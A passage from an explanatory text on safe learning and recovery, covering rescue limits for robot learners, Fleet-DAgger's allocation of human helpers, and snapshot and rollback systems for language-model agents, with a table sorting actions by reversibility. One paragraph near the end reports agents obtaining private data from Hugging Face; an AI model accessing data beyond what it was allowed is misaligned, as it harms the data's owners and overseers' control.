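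Turchetta and colleagues also limit how often each student may need a rescue, and the learning algorithm penalises the student for exceeding that limit. This guarantees a maximum number of failures once the teacher is gone. Suppose a trained student needs at most six rescues and fails at most four times in 1,000 episodes. Without the teacher, each rescue would at worst become a failure, so the student would fail at most ten times. The guarantee holds only if the algorithm has found a policy that stays within the limits on both rescues and failures.

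Google's robot received a penalty whenever it triggered the recovery policy, which probably helps explain why it needed the policy less over time. SafeExplorer's learner is penalized indirectly, because it receives no reward during a recovery.

An unreliable net can increase the number of falls even if most recoveries succeed. Suppose a robot without a net falls once in 100 episodes. If 8.7 per cent of recoveries fail, as on Ant, a robot that uses the net 12 times in 100 episodes falls slightly more often. On HalfCheetah, recoveries failed less than a fortieth as often, so the robot would have to use the net about 460 times in 100 episodes to fall as often as it would without one. The PPO version with Recovery RL's records fell more often on Ant than PPO without a net. Daneshmand and colleagues attribute this to a cycle in which the learner kept getting into unsafe states, the recoveries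 kept failing, and the learner never learned to avoid those states by itself.

### Human helpers for a fleet

When many robots learn in parallel outside a simulator, human helpers have to rescue the ones that get stuck, and there are usually far fewer helpers than robots. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies how to divide the helpers' time. A helper can take over a robot by remote control before it fails, or reset it by hand afterwards. The robots share one policy, which learns only by imitating the helpers' remote control, so it avoids the problem of assigning credit after a handover.

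Under the paper's own rule, free helpers go first to robots that have failed and stand idle, then to robots whose policy is uncertain, and then to robots that a safety critic rates as at risk. For an initial period, helpers leave failed robots where they are, because the policy is still so poor that a robot would soon fail again after a reset, and the helpers' time is better spent showing robots what to do.

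The simulated tests used 100 robots and ten programs acting as human helpers. A reset took five steps, so ten helpers could do at most two resets per step. If each robot failed more than once every 50 steps, the helpers would fall behind even if they did nothing else. Choosing the right robots to help therefore matters more as the fleet grows. Hoque and colleagues measured the fleet's reward per unit of helpers' time, and their rule scored up to 8.8 times as high as the alternatives.

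In the hardest task, where a robot hand turns a cube, the same rule led to more resets than the other rules. Hoque and colleagues suspect that the robots could not yet do the task without help, so resetting them promptly only gave them more chances to drop the cube. If dropping the cube did damage, leaving the failed robots idle would have been safer.

The rule also did better in a test with four real robot arms and two people, but only by a small margin. People often choose arbitrarily between equally good ways to push a block, so a policy that imitates them looks uncertain even when it doesn't need help.

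### Undoing what a software agent has done

A language-model agent that edits files and runs programs can return to an earlier state in a way that no car can. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Planarian*, describe a system that does this for the agent's own machine and for some outside services:

1. Between two of the agent's actions, the system freezes the sandbox and saves a snapshot of its files and running programs. It also notes how far the agent has got in its series of requests to outside services.
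2. Whenever the agent later changes an outside database, the system first saves the old values.
3. For a rollback, it reverses the changes to the database, latest first, and then restores the files and programs.
4. It tells the agent which state it is in now and how earlier attempts from there ended.

Step 3 has to undo changes in reverse order. If the agent raised a price from 10 to 12 and then to 15, the system has to restore 12 before 10. If the system restored only the database or only the agent's machine, a report on that machine could contradict the database.

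The agent keeps its memory of the failed attempt, so it can avoid repeating the mistake. *AgentRewind* (2026) instead returns both the environment and the agent's record of events to an earlier state. Before this happens, the agent writes itself a note about what it has learned, such as which ideas were wrong.

Snapshots also make parallel runs easier. From one snapshot, Guo and colleagues' system can start several copies that each try something different without disturbing the others' files. The copies can't share a database that only lets the system undo changes, because one copy's rollback could undo another's work. In tests on computer and database administration, the system made tasks take 1 to 3 per cent longer. In a Mario game, an agent that could retry from snapshots scored 15 times as much as one that couldn't.

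The system refuses any request to an outside service that it couldn't reverse. The prototype can reverse database changes, assuming nobody else is using the same data. If a customer has already placed an order at the wrong price, restoring the old price doesn't cancel the order.

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort an agent's actions by how far anyone can undo them.

| Kind of action | Example | What undoing it takes |
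|---|---|---|
| No effect on the world | reading a file | nothing |
| Reversible | creating a file | deleting the file |
| Compensable | sending an email, booking a ticket | a correction, a cancellation fee |
| Irreversible | a settled payment, deleting the only copy of some data | impossible |

One paper shows that, under certain assumptions, an agent that has to change its plans halfway should go back to just before the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new plan. Going back further wastes good work, and going back less far leaves the conflict in place. In tests with simulated tools, this rule gave results about as good as restarting from the beginning and discarded less than a tenth as many completed steps. Some actions, such as sending an email, still can't be undone, however good the plan or model is.

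A rollback cannot undo a data leak, because it restores the agent's machine but leaves the recipient with a copy. When OpenAI's agents obtained private data from Hugging Face in July 2026, resetting their sandboxes could not have made the data private again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, found that rollback was the rarest of the capabilities it examined, and the ability to undo outside effects such as payments and deletions was rarer still.

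For such actions the failure boundary lies just before the agent sends the message or makes the payment, so any check has to come earlier. A system can refuse the action, ask a person, or hold the message in an outbox until the rest of the task is finished. Zhai and colleagues recommend moving irreversible steps to the end of a task and building tools that allow cancellation. But an outbox doesn't help if the agent needs a reply before it can continue.
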